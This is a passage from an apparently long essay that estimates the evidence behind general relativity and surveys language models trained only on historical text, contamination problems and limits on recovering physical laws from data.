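This calculation depends on the choice of prior. A wide prior was reasonable because electricity, the other long-range force that physicists knew, pulls on different bodies very differently. But someone might have thought a tiny deviation as likely as a large one. If every order of magnitude from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁸ was equally probable, half of the probability was already below 10⁻⁹, and Eötvös's result gives only one bit. With the wide prior, if ten materials had ten independent ratios of gravitational to inertial mass, nine comparisons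 at his precision would give about 270 bits.

These bits are also no evidence against Newton's theory, which Einstein wanted to replace. Newton used the same mass for inertia and gravity, which makes his laws shorter, so a preference for short theories gives no reason to look for a deeper explanation. Equal fall became a strong constraint only in combination with special relativity, because the obvious ways of combining Newtonian gravity with special relativity predicted unequal fall.

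Mercury can be counted in a similar way. In general relativity, the point at which a planet comes closest to the Sun advances with every orbit by

6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²)) radians

where M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this is about 0.104 arcseconds, and 415 orbits per century make 43 arcseconds. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

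Jefferys and Berger, in *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, compare general relativity with a modified Newtonian law, in which gravity falls off as the distance to the power 2 + ε. The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed such a law in 1894, and an ε of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ produces the whole drift. The observed value in their example is 41.6 ± 2.0 arcseconds. If the modified law could have produced a drift in either direction, with a typical size of 50 arcseconds, general relativity makes the observation about 28 times more probable, which is 4.8 bits of evidence in its favor.

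| Observation | Rival explanation | Bits against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fall to one part in 10⁹ | Ratio anywhere from 0 to 2 | 30 |
| | Deviation equally likely at every scale down to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
| | Newton, with one mass in both roles | 0 |
| Mercury, 41.6 ± 2.0 arcseconds | Newton, with no hidden matter | about 310 |
| | The 1913 draft, 18 arcseconds | about 100 |
| | Modified law, typical drift 5,000 arcseconds | 11 |
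| | Modified law, typical drift 50 arcseconds | 5 |
| | Modified law, with ε chosen to fit | slightly below 0 |

The figures of 310 and 100 bits are too high in practice, because they were calculated as if the measurement error were perfectly understood and there were no hidden planet or dust. Five bits is a fairer estimate against the rivals that astronomers took seriously, and a hypothesis with ε chosen to fit needs a lower prior to account for that choice. Einstein had known for some time that the draft failed on Mercury and kept it anyway. Mercury therefore did little to lead him to the theory, but it was a very useful check once he had reached it by other means.

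The drift had been known for decades by then, and some philosophers have asked how a fact everyone accepts can support a new theory, since its probability is already 1. The table avoids this problem by using the probability of the drift under each theory, regardless of when people learned of it. The drift's earlier discovery would matter only if Einstein had used it to tune his equations.

### How many theories were left

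Several weak constraints can single out a theory when they work together. Norton gives the modern shortcut to the field equations. Suppose that matter determines curvature through an equation with T_μν on one side. The other side must depend only on the metric and its first and second derivatives, must be proportional to the second derivatives, and must keep its form in every coordinate system. This leaves two building blocks:

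α R_μν + β R g_μν

Conservation of energy and momentum requires the divergence of this expression to be zero. (The divergence measures how much of a quantity appears or disappears at a point.) By a theorem of geometry, the divergence of R_μν is half the gradient of R, so α/2 + β = 0 and β = −α/2. This is where the ½ in Einstein's equations comes from. Agreement with Newton's theory in weak fields then fixes α.

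In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a stronger result, which doesn't assume that the expression is proportional to the second derivatives. In four dimensions, the only possibilities are a multiple of Einstein's left-hand side plus a multiple of the metric itself. The second multiple is the cosmological constant, which speeds up or slows down the expansion of the universe. Its value can only be found by observation. Einstein introduced it in 1917 and later abandoned it, but since 1998 astronomers have found that it is probably not zero.

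A second route starts from particles. In quantum theory, a force comes from a field whose particles have a certain spin, and a long-range force like gravity needs massless particles. With spin 1, as in electromagnetism, like charges repel, so two masses would push each other apart. With spin 0, gravity would not bend light. That leaves spin 2. In 1964 the American physicist Steven Weinberg showed that a massless spin-2 particle must act with equal strength on every form of energy, so the theory implies that all bodies fall equally and doesn't need to assume it. In 1970 Stanley Deser, also an American physicist, showed that adding up the field's effects on itself leads to Einstein's equations.

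Balani and Panda cite a reply to Zahavy which objects that the physicist Richard Feynman reached the same equations from quantum field theory, largely by deduction. This is a fair point about whether the falling observer was necessary, but it is weaker evidence about inference from sparse data, since quantum field theory summarises an enormous number of experiments that nobody had done in 1907.

Each of these results also rules out some alternatives by assumption. Lovelock's theorem assumes no field besides the metric, no extra dimensions, no higher derivatives and no direct influence between distant points. The spin-2 argument assumes that the particle has no mass, although a tiny mass would change gravity only at very large distances. In 1961, Carl Brans and Robert Dicke added a second field to general relativity. Their theory's predictions approach Einstein's as an adjustable number in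 it grows, and radio signals to the Cassini spacecraft showed in 2003 that this number must be above about 40,000. Logic alone does not exclude the theory, and measurements can only force its predictions closer to Einstein's.

One such alternative was a serious rival. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory that described gravity by a single number at each point of space and time. It respected special relativity and conserved energy and momentum. All bodies also fell at the same rate in it, so the thirty bits of evidence from equal fall could not distinguish it from Einstein's theory. But it predicted that light does not bend and that Mercury's orbit drifts backwards by about 7 arcseconds per century. Observation was needed to decide between the two theories, and Mercury's measured drift was enough.

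The theorems came half a century later, but Einstein already had a rough version of the same idea. In 1913 he explained that the conservation of energy and momentum gives a general method for finding a unique set of field equations, and he used it to derive the equations of the draft. Those equations were wrong because one of his other assumptions was wrong.

This matters for Yudkowsky's starting figure of 100 million theories. One commenter objected that the number of possibilities was small, given what physicists already knew about gravity and mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that those constraints are also evidence. He is right, and this is why the possibilities are hard to count. Another commenter thought that most of the bits went into choosing curved geometry as the framework. This seems likely, but nobody has worked out how many bits that choice took.

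### What took the place of new data

Einstein had a lot of evidence, but most of it reached him as finished theories. Astronomers had spent centuries recording the positions of planets, and Newton's law condensed those records into one equation. If the exponent in that law could have been anything within a range of about 1, knowing that it is 2 to within 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ provides about 23 bits. Einstein used all of this evidence by requiring his theory to agree with Newton's in weak fields, so he did not have to look at planetary tables. Maxwell's equations similarly condensed the evidence about electricity, magnetism and light. Norton describes Einstein as having found special relativity encoded in Maxwell's theory.

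The guides that rested on measurements were also the reliable ones. Einstein hoped that the other masses in the universe would fully determine a body's inertia, but they do not in the final theory, and he eventually gave up the idea. He thought that writing the laws in the same form for all coordinates extended relativity to accelerated motion, but in 1917 the German physicist Erich Kretschmann objected that theorists could write almost any theory in such a form. When the original equivalence principle conflicted with the conservation of momentum in 1912, Einstein kept conservation and gave up the principle's original form.

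A taste for simple mathematics was not a much safer guide on its own. In 1912 the German physicist Max Abraham published a theory of gravity whose elegance convinced Einstein for two weeks. Einstein then called it untenable and complained to Besso that it came only from considerations of mathematical beauty. Yet in November 1915 he reached the answer quickly by using natural mathematical expressions, and by 1933 he was telling an audience in Oxford that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. Norton argues that Einstein learned this preference from his own success, in which case he did not have it as a prior when he began.

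The best defense of Yudkowsky is that a better reasoner could have reached general relativity much sooner from the same evidence. The history supports this. Very little relevant data appeared between 1907 and 1915, so Einstein spent those eight years almost entirely thinking. Norton estimates that he lost about three of them by neglecting mathematical simplicity. The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem in 1915 and was soon close behind him. Zahavy, too, thinks that current AI systems could in theory find mistakes like Einstein's about weak fields by testing which assumptions to drop.

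The ingredients of general relativity were also older than Einstein's work. Newton's pendulum tests date from the 1680s, Riemann's geometry from 1854 and Maxwell's equations from the 1860s. Astronomers knew about Mercury's drift by 1859, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light. A much better reasoner with a good library could plausibly have written down general relativity by about 1890 and ranked it above Newton's theory. This can't be checked directly, but researchers have begun to train language models only on old texts to test something similar.

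Without the work on electricity and light, the pendulum experiments and planetary tables would still have shown that all objects fall with the same acceleration and that gravity follows an inverse-square law. But they would have given no reason to think that gravity travels at the speed of light, and a reasoner with only those records would have had little reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Hall's small change to the exponent in Newton's law.

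## Language models trained only on old text

Nobody can test whether a better physicist would have needed the eight years Einstein took to find general relativity, because every living physicist already knows the theory. Developers can keep a discovery from a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, by training it only on documents older than the discovery. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. Hassabis thinks this would test whether an AI has general intelligence, according to 张 (2026), a Chinese newspaper article titled *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?").

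The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of that year, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a first calculation of how much the Sun bends starlight, and Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus for curved spaces was ten years old. A model that had read all this would start halfway through Einstein's eight years of work on general relativity. It would still have to describe gravity by the metric and find the field equations, which took him four more years.

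### Rules for a fair test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed a similar test in *The Einstein Test*, a year before Hassabis. They have since worked out a protocol with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone. Developers first hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and gathers all the knowledge that preceded it. The system may learn from this collection and consult it during the test, but the testers check that it has learned from nothing else.

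The testers then describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experimental result, the team supplies it, provided that people of the period had it or could have obtained it. Otherwise, the system may design another experiment, which the team must carry out. The test ends when the system announces success, keeps giving a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes only if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

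The problems have to be described carefully. The group warns against a "guiding hand", meaning hints about which facts matter that only hindsight could provide. Their own example shows how easy it is to include one. They suggest testing for special relativity by asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It was a consequence of Einstein's theory, and physicists first measured it in 1938, so asking about it gives away part of the answer.

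### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to this in a project called Machina Mirabilis. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. He then gave it prompts about black-body radiation (the light that hot objects emit), the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal), relativity, and the elevator thought experiment, Einstein's illustration of the equivalence principle.

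Before further training, the model favoured classical ideas. In its best-known later answer, on the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. 张 calls this close to the idea of the light quantum, but reports that the model failed in most cases and mainly imitated the phrasing of old texts.

Imitation could explain the pulses too. In 1897 the British physicist George Stokes argued that X-rays were a long series of separate pulses, so the idea was available in English before 1900. What Einstein added in 1905 was a formula. Each quantum of light carries an energy of h × f, where h is Planck's constant and f is the frequency of the light, so the fastest electrons leave the metal with an energy of

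h × f − W

where W is the energy needed to escape. An answer without a link between energy and frequency has not reached the light quantum. The fact that most needed explaining was also missing from the model's reading. In 1902 the German physicist Philipp Lenard found that brighter light frees more electrons but does not make them faster. A model whose text stops at 1900 can only get this from the prompt.

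*GPT-1905*, by Hla (username mhla), describes a second model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. Its training text therefore covers Planck's early work but not special relativity. Asking both models the same questions could help estimate how much difference five years of physics makes.

The later stages of Hla's training used modern language models to write training data and judge answers. This is a serious weakness, because those models were trained on text that covers quantum theory and relativity. If such a judge rewards the better of two physics answers, each verdict can give Hla up to one bit about the right theory. Ten thousand verdicts could give it up to 10,000 bits, ten times the length assumed earlier for a statement of general relativity. In practice far less will get through, but the amount is hard to measure.

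Picking out the good answers afterwards has a similar effect. Someone who reads a hundred answers and reports the one that resembles modern physics has contributed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, prove that discoveries come with mistakes at a predictable rate. They consider statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If a model's guesses among these are true with an average probability γ, it should produce

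γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every falsehood. With γ at one half, that is one discovery per falsehood. At 1%, it is one per 99. A few striking answers among many failures are therefore what a weak guesser would produce, and the striking answers mean little unless the experimenter also counts the failures.

### How later knowledge gets in

The best-documented model of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) chose the date because American works from before 1931 are out of copyright. General relativity was famous by then, so talkie cannot be used for Hassabis's test. The paper suggests testing it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory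 of computing machines.

In the simpler tests run so far, researchers gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and calculated how improbable each one was under the model, in bits per byte of text. This surprisal rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The result confirms that the model lacks most later knowledge and gives a rough measure of how fast the future becomes unpredictable.

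In another test, smaller and larger models trained on the same old text had to write short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. They had 100 tries at each problem and needed only one correct answer. They did much worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but the model could also have made this change by luck in 100 tries.

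Levine and colleagues found that later information had leaked into their model, although they call such models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

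Questions about later events and discoveries can help show whether newer text has leaked into a model's training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues use an existing distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from text that states them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The names of Roosevelt's laws are arbitrary, so a model that gives them was trained on text written after 1930. A correct theory of gravity is harder to judge, because the model might have inferred it or learned it from later text.

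Later text gets into the training data because libraries attach wrong dates to documents, and because new editions of old books have modern introductions and footnotes. The makers of talkie filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but a filter would have to catch almost all later text. If one in 10,000 of Hla's 22 billion tokens came from later text, that would be 2.2 million tokens, or about 16 books, and a popular account of relativity takes up only a few pages. A small model might not learn much from a passage that appears once in its training data, but a better learner would, so leaks become more of a problem as models improve.

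Removing the leaks also lowers quality. All the old text comes from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw scans achieves 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Modern scanning models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

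Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep later knowledge out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses from the text. A language model also needs example questions and answers before it can hold a conversation, and modern examples carry modern ideas, so they built every answer from an old document, using only words from that document and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped to write the first 1,000 questions and to choose the best examples. TypewriterLM predicted text about events after 1913 less well than text about earlier events, whereas a modern model predicted both about equally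 well.

Cleaner training has not made these models good at science. Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice science questions from school exams, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
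| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap is unfair to the old models, because some questions mention things that postdate their training text. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained on modern web pages with the same amount of computing, and found that leaving out these questions roughly halved the difference. Still, GPT-1900 does no better than chance on the harder questions, so there is little reason to expect it to discover the theory of relativity.

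### Hiding the terms instead of the knowledge

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers use modern models and try to hide their later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to behave as if it were 1911 does not reliably remove this knowledge, especially when it is connected to the question only by cause and effect.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the terms of their field and tests whether a model can reconstruct the technical solution. This prevents the model from answering by matching names, but it may still recognise the problem from its structure. The puzzle's writer also knows the solution and has to decide which features of the original problem to keep.

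*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a small experiment to show the difficulty. An open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the known facts. One version of the test kept the names. Another replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. A third had neither names nor statistics. Each question was asked 12 times in each version.

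| Question | With names | Without names | Without names or statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without names, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing, but it still chose relativity every time. The proposed explanation is that the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which relativity uses for moving bodies, is recognisable whatever letters are used. The model might also have preferred relativity on its merits, and one case asked 12 times is too little evidence to tell. Either way, relativity is an especially poor subject for a test that only changes the names.

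Models can also be tested on discoveries made after their knowledge ends. Uzunoglu and colleagues did this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data occurred exactly once, which suggests that a collection rich in rare facts helps. But the models received precise questions with answers of a known form, whereas general relativity began with a decision about what needed explaining.

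### What such a test measures

The training text of even a small historical model is not sparse data. Hla's second model needs 0.787 bits per byte to encode text it has not seen. If a token averages four bytes, its 40 billion training tokens hold about 126 billion bits after the model has removed the redundancy it can find. That total includes some scanning errors, but it is about 1,900 times the raw data in three frames of the apple film. Unlike the film, the text also includes the results of centuries of experiments.

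Hla's first collection contains far more text than any scientist reads. Someone who read 250 words a minute for four hours a day would get through about 440 million words in 20 years, and the collection is nearly 40 times as large. Einstein developed his theories after reading much less, though he also learned from physical experience and from teachers, and he read works in German that an English collection mostly leaves out. Models trained with current methods therefore seem to use text very inefficiently, and improving those methods may matter more than adding text.

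The prompts also add information. Suppose a physicist in 1911 could have listed 1,000 facts and puzzles that might be important. There are about 166 million ways to pick three of them, so a prompt that presents the right three supplies about 27 bits, as much as it took to pick one theory out of the 100 million in Yudkowsky's example. The length of the list is a guess, but a list ten times longer would raise the figure to 37 bits. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) puts this choice near the centre of the problem, and argues that a breakthrough in physics requires a system that can identify the right questions and hold on to a risky hypothesis long enough to test it.

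The elevator in Hla's prompts gives away even more, because it contains the equivalence principle, the premise that Zahavy thinks a language model could not invent. A model that got from the elevator to the bending of light would show that it can draw a consequence from Einstein's idea, but not whether it could have had the idea itself. To test that, the prompts would have to leave out the elevator and perhaps ask only what is unsatisfactory about the physics of the day. The protocol of Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues comes closer, because it warns against such hints, but the testers still tell the system which problems to solve.

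### Success, failure and the apple

To show that it had discovered general relativity, a model trained only on old text would have to produce equations. In the 1870s the British mathematician William Clifford speculated that matter and its motion might be nothing but changes in the curvature of space, so a model trained on old English text could produce the statement that gravity is curvature without discovering anything. If a model that had passed careful checks for leaks produced field equations that gave the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbital precession, that would refute the view that language models cannot make this kind of conceptual jump. It would also support Yudkowsky's 2025 argument that better thinking can get much more out of existing evidence, especially if the model's training text ended years before 1907.

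Success in these experiments would not support the strong form of the apple claim, because the model would have read about measurements of light and planets that the film does not contain. At most, success would make it more plausible that a reasoner with a large library could think of general relativity, whether or not it saw the apple.

A failure would show even less about the limits of inference, because it could not show that the data were insufficient. Einstein found the theory with the records of his time, so they contained enough information. A model's failure must therefore come from its learning, its search or gaps in its collection. To find out whether a set of records is insufficient, an experimenter would have to take records away, such as everything about electricity and light, and see whether a model that had succeeded before now failed.

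No model has come close enough for that to be worth trying. Far larger models trained on modern text already contribute to research. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. GPT-1900's small size and poor training are enough to explain its failure at a much harder problem.

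Larger historical models are on the way, but there may not be enough old text for very strong ones. In April 2026 the makers of talkie said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie's 13-billion-parameter version among the largest of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text up to 1930, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The portion from before 1911 is smaller, so a serious attempt at Hassabis's test probably has to wait for methods that learn more from each page.

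## Recovering formulas and hidden rules from measurements

To test whether a method can discover laws, a researcher can invent a formula, generate noisy measurements from it, and check whether the method recovers the formula. This avoids most of the leaks that occur when a real law is hidden from a model by training it on old text. It also lets researchers calculate how much data any method would need.

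### How much noise a formula can survive

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues derived such a limit in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2023). They take a formula, calculate its value at N random points, and add a random error with standard deviation s to each result. The reasoner sees the points and the noisy results, and has to find the form of the formula but not the exact values of its constants.

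Their criterion is the description length, the space it takes to record both the formula and the data with the formula's help. For a formula with k adjustable constants, this is approximately

(N/2) × ln(2πe × E) + ((k + 1)/2) × ln N − ln p

where E is the mean squared error with the best choice of constants and p is the formula's prior probability. The three terms are the cost of recording the errors, the constants and the formula itself. The formula with the shortest total is also the most probable one given the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and his colleagues based p on how often operations such as addition and multiplication occur in a collection of existing equations, so part of the prior comes from human scientists.

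The true formula has to compete with trivial ones, such as a plain constant. A constant costs very little to state, but all the variation that the true formula would explain then counts as error. If V is the variance of the true formula's values over the measured range, the truth saves

(N/2) × log₂(1 + V/s²) bits

on errors. It loses when its extra length and extra constants cost more than that. Half of log₂(1 + V/s²) is also Shannon's formula for the most information that one measurement with this kind of noise can carry. The limit therefore works like the unicity distance of a cipher, with the formula as the key and the measurements as the letters.

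Suppose the true formula has three adjustable parameters and takes 30 more bits to state than a constant. The table gives the noise level at which the constant becomes the better description, as a multiple of the typical variation in the formula's values.

| Measurements | Noise at which the formula is lost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 2.6 |

With 100 measurements, a reasoner could find the formula even if the noise were slightly larger than the signal. With ten, the noise can be at most about a tenth of the signal, although the approximation is rough for so few points. The tolerable noise keeps rising with the number of measurements, so enough data can overcome any fixed amount of noise.

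These thresholds are upper bounds, because some other wrong formula may have a shorter description than the true one at a lower noise level than the constant does. Fajardo-Fontiveros and his colleagues searched for formulas with a program that changes a formula piece by piece and keeps track of the most plausible versions. For one formula with two variables, they generated 40 sets of 100 measurements at each noise level. Up to a noise of about 0.6, no wrong formula had a shorter description than the true one in any set. Above that, some sets had a wrong formula with a shorter description, and above 2 nearly all of them did. Above about 3, most of the surviving formulas were trivial or very simple.

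The program could predict new data well without finding the right formula. When the noise was very high, its predictions were as good as possible even with the wrong formula, because nearly all the remaining error was noise. When the noise was low, the right formula predicted almost perfectly, while a neural network trained on the same points stopped improving because it could only interpolate between them. Predictions were worst near the threshold.

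The claim that no method can do better applies to reasoners with the same data and the same prior. Someone who knows that the quantity must be positive, or that it can't depend on the choice of units, can rule out many formulas in advance. That shortens the description of the true formula and raises the threshold.

### When more data of the same kind does not help

*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) describes a diverse set of formulas that appears near the threshold and explains the same data in conflicting ways. A reasoner who reports only the best formula will sound more certain than the data allow.

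Even noiseless data can fit several different laws. Suppose a quantity u varies along a line and over time, and someone records it perfectly as e^(x+t), where x is position and t is time. Its rate of change over time equals u itself, the slope of u along the line, and the curvature of u along the line. Each equality is a possible law of motion, and more points from the same recording would fit all three. Starting the system in the shape of a sine wave would distinguish them, because the wave would grow if the rate of change equals u, drift sideways if it equals the slope, and fade if it equals the curvature.

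*Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) provides thresholds for judging whether noisy data single out one differential equation. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* shows that, for many important problems about systems that change over time, no algorithm can succeed by letting a single quantity grow without limit, whether the amount of data or the size of the model.

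Even with enough data, finding the formula can be difficult, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the formula's depth and finding the best one is computationally hard in many versions of the problem. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that people confuse this difficulty with a shortage of data. The amount of data a learner needs depends mainly on how sharply the formulas can react to small changes in their inputs, and much less on how many formulas there are. A faster or cleverer reasoner could therefore gain a lot where the data already suffice and only the search is hard.

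### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict the positions of planets also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the positions of the planets and suns into 20 billion tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

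To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies form the state, which determines everything that happens next. The researchers invented 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state, trained the model briefly on each, and looked at how it extended the answers to new cases. A model that organises orbits by their Newtonian state should give similar answers for two moments with nearly the same state, whatever the task. This model often gave different answers for very similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

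They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Training on more solar systems did not make its predictions follow Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the model's predictions for each of five sets of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true state as input.

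Part of this failure may come from the data. A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, but it does affect the force on the planet. The mass shows up only in the small wobble the planet causes in its sun. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 of the Earth-Sun distance, and the model recorded positions in steps nearly three times as large, so it had little chance of working out the masses of unfamiliar planets. But the positions clearly show the distances, and three of the five laws still don't include distance.

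The probe gave similar results for Othello, a board game in which players place and flip black and white pieces. Models trained on 20 million games suggested a legal move about 90% of the time. When the researchers then trained such a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Its original training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and it had learned enough about the position to do that.

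A learning system can recover Newton's law from orbital data. Vafa and his colleagues mention an earlier project that did so with a neural network whose designers had adapted its architecture to the problem, and so supplied part of the prior. But predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses are enough. The orbit model shows only that a system can become excellent at prediction without learning the law that produced its data, even when that law fits on one line and the data run to billions of tokens.

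### Falling objects in generated video

*PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025) tested eight video-generating models on falling objects. The researchers hung household objects from invisible wires, dropped them, and filmed 361 falls at 120 frames per second. Each model received the first frame of a fall and had to generate the rest. The models had trained on vast collections of video that must have included many falling objects, yet in many of the generated videos the object hung in the air, drifted sideways or rose. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones.

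The researchers then trained one of the weaker models, Open-Sora, on simulated falls. Its average position error fell from 0.175 to 0.076, while the best of the models without this training scored 0.138. Performance stopped improving at around 5,000 two-second clips. These contain 160,000 frames of falling objects, compared with three in the apple story, though 5,000 clips is a modest number by machine learning standards. Training on the same clips from a random starting point gave much worse results, so the model's earlier training on general video had helped.

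But the improved model had not fully learned how objects fall. In its training clips, objects hung 0.5 to 1.5 metres high and one to three metres from the camera. At greater heights and distances, its average error in the time of impact rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds.

The researchers also examined what a single image cannot determine. Suppose the camera is half a metre above the ground, and an object appears on a line of sight that rises half a metre for every metre of distance. An object one metre away would be one metre high and take 0.45 seconds to land. A larger object three metres away would be two metres high and take 0.64 seconds, but it would look the same in the first frame. The apple film has the same problem of scale, and an ideal model would generate a range of falls in the right proportions.

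The researchers retrained the model on clips with this ambiguity, chose 50 starting images and generated 128 videos from each. Each fall they examined was physically possible for some object at some distance. But in all 50 cases, the range of landing times did not match the range that gravity and perspective imply. The model could generate a plausible fall but did not represent the uncertainty correctly, which a reasoner with sparse data needs to do.

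### Watching and testing

Unlike the orbit model and the video models, a scientist can choose what to observe next, which changes how much information each observation provides.

Suppose a reasoner gives even odds that two objects attract each other at very short range. In a film of the objects, only one frame in a hundred shows them close enough to tell. Each frame then provides an average of 0.01 bits about the question, regardless of its file size. Placing the objects close together and watching once provides nearly the full bit needed to answer it.

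Choosing what to test also helps when there are many possible causes. Imagine a machine with 20 switches, only one of which affects its output. Watching the machine while nobody touches the switches provides no information about which one matters. Flipping half of the remaining candidates at a time and checking whether the output changes will identify it in at most five tests, because five yes-or-no results can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. If two switches always move together, you have to flip one without the other to tell which one matters.

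This is the strongest version of titotal's objection that a scientist has to isolate one variable at a time. It applies fully to Yudkowsky's machine with a webcam, which cannot remove the air or place a heavy ball next to the apple. It is much weaker against an agent that can run experiments in a laboratory, in a simulator, or by asking people to do things for it. Such an agent can create the conditions under which rival theories predict different results instead of waiting for them to occur.

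An agent that can run experiments is still limited by time and money, and some systems are out of its reach. Nobody could move Mercury or schedule an eclipse, so astronomers who wanted to test general relativity had to wait for the right conditions. The agent also needs some idea of the rival theories to choose a useful experiment.

### Familiar laws with changes

Several groups have built simulated worlds in which a language model chooses experiments, receives the results and submits a law. The correct law differs from those of the real world, so the model can't recite it from memory.

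*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks made by altering known laws in 12 areas of physics. Each area has three versions of the law at each of three levels of difficulty, and each version appears alone, in a simple system and in a complicated one. According to *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the model knows from the start which variables matter and can make only a limited number of measurements.

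That leaves a fairly small hypothesis space. Suppose the altered law is a force that depends on two masses and a distance, each raised to one of 20 possible exponents. That gives 8,000 combinations, or about 13 bits. After one measurement to set the constant, a single further measurement accurate to six digits could carry about 20 bits. A perfect reasoner with noiseless data would therefore need very few experiments in the simplest tasks. The complicated systems are harder because the model has to infer the force from other measurements.

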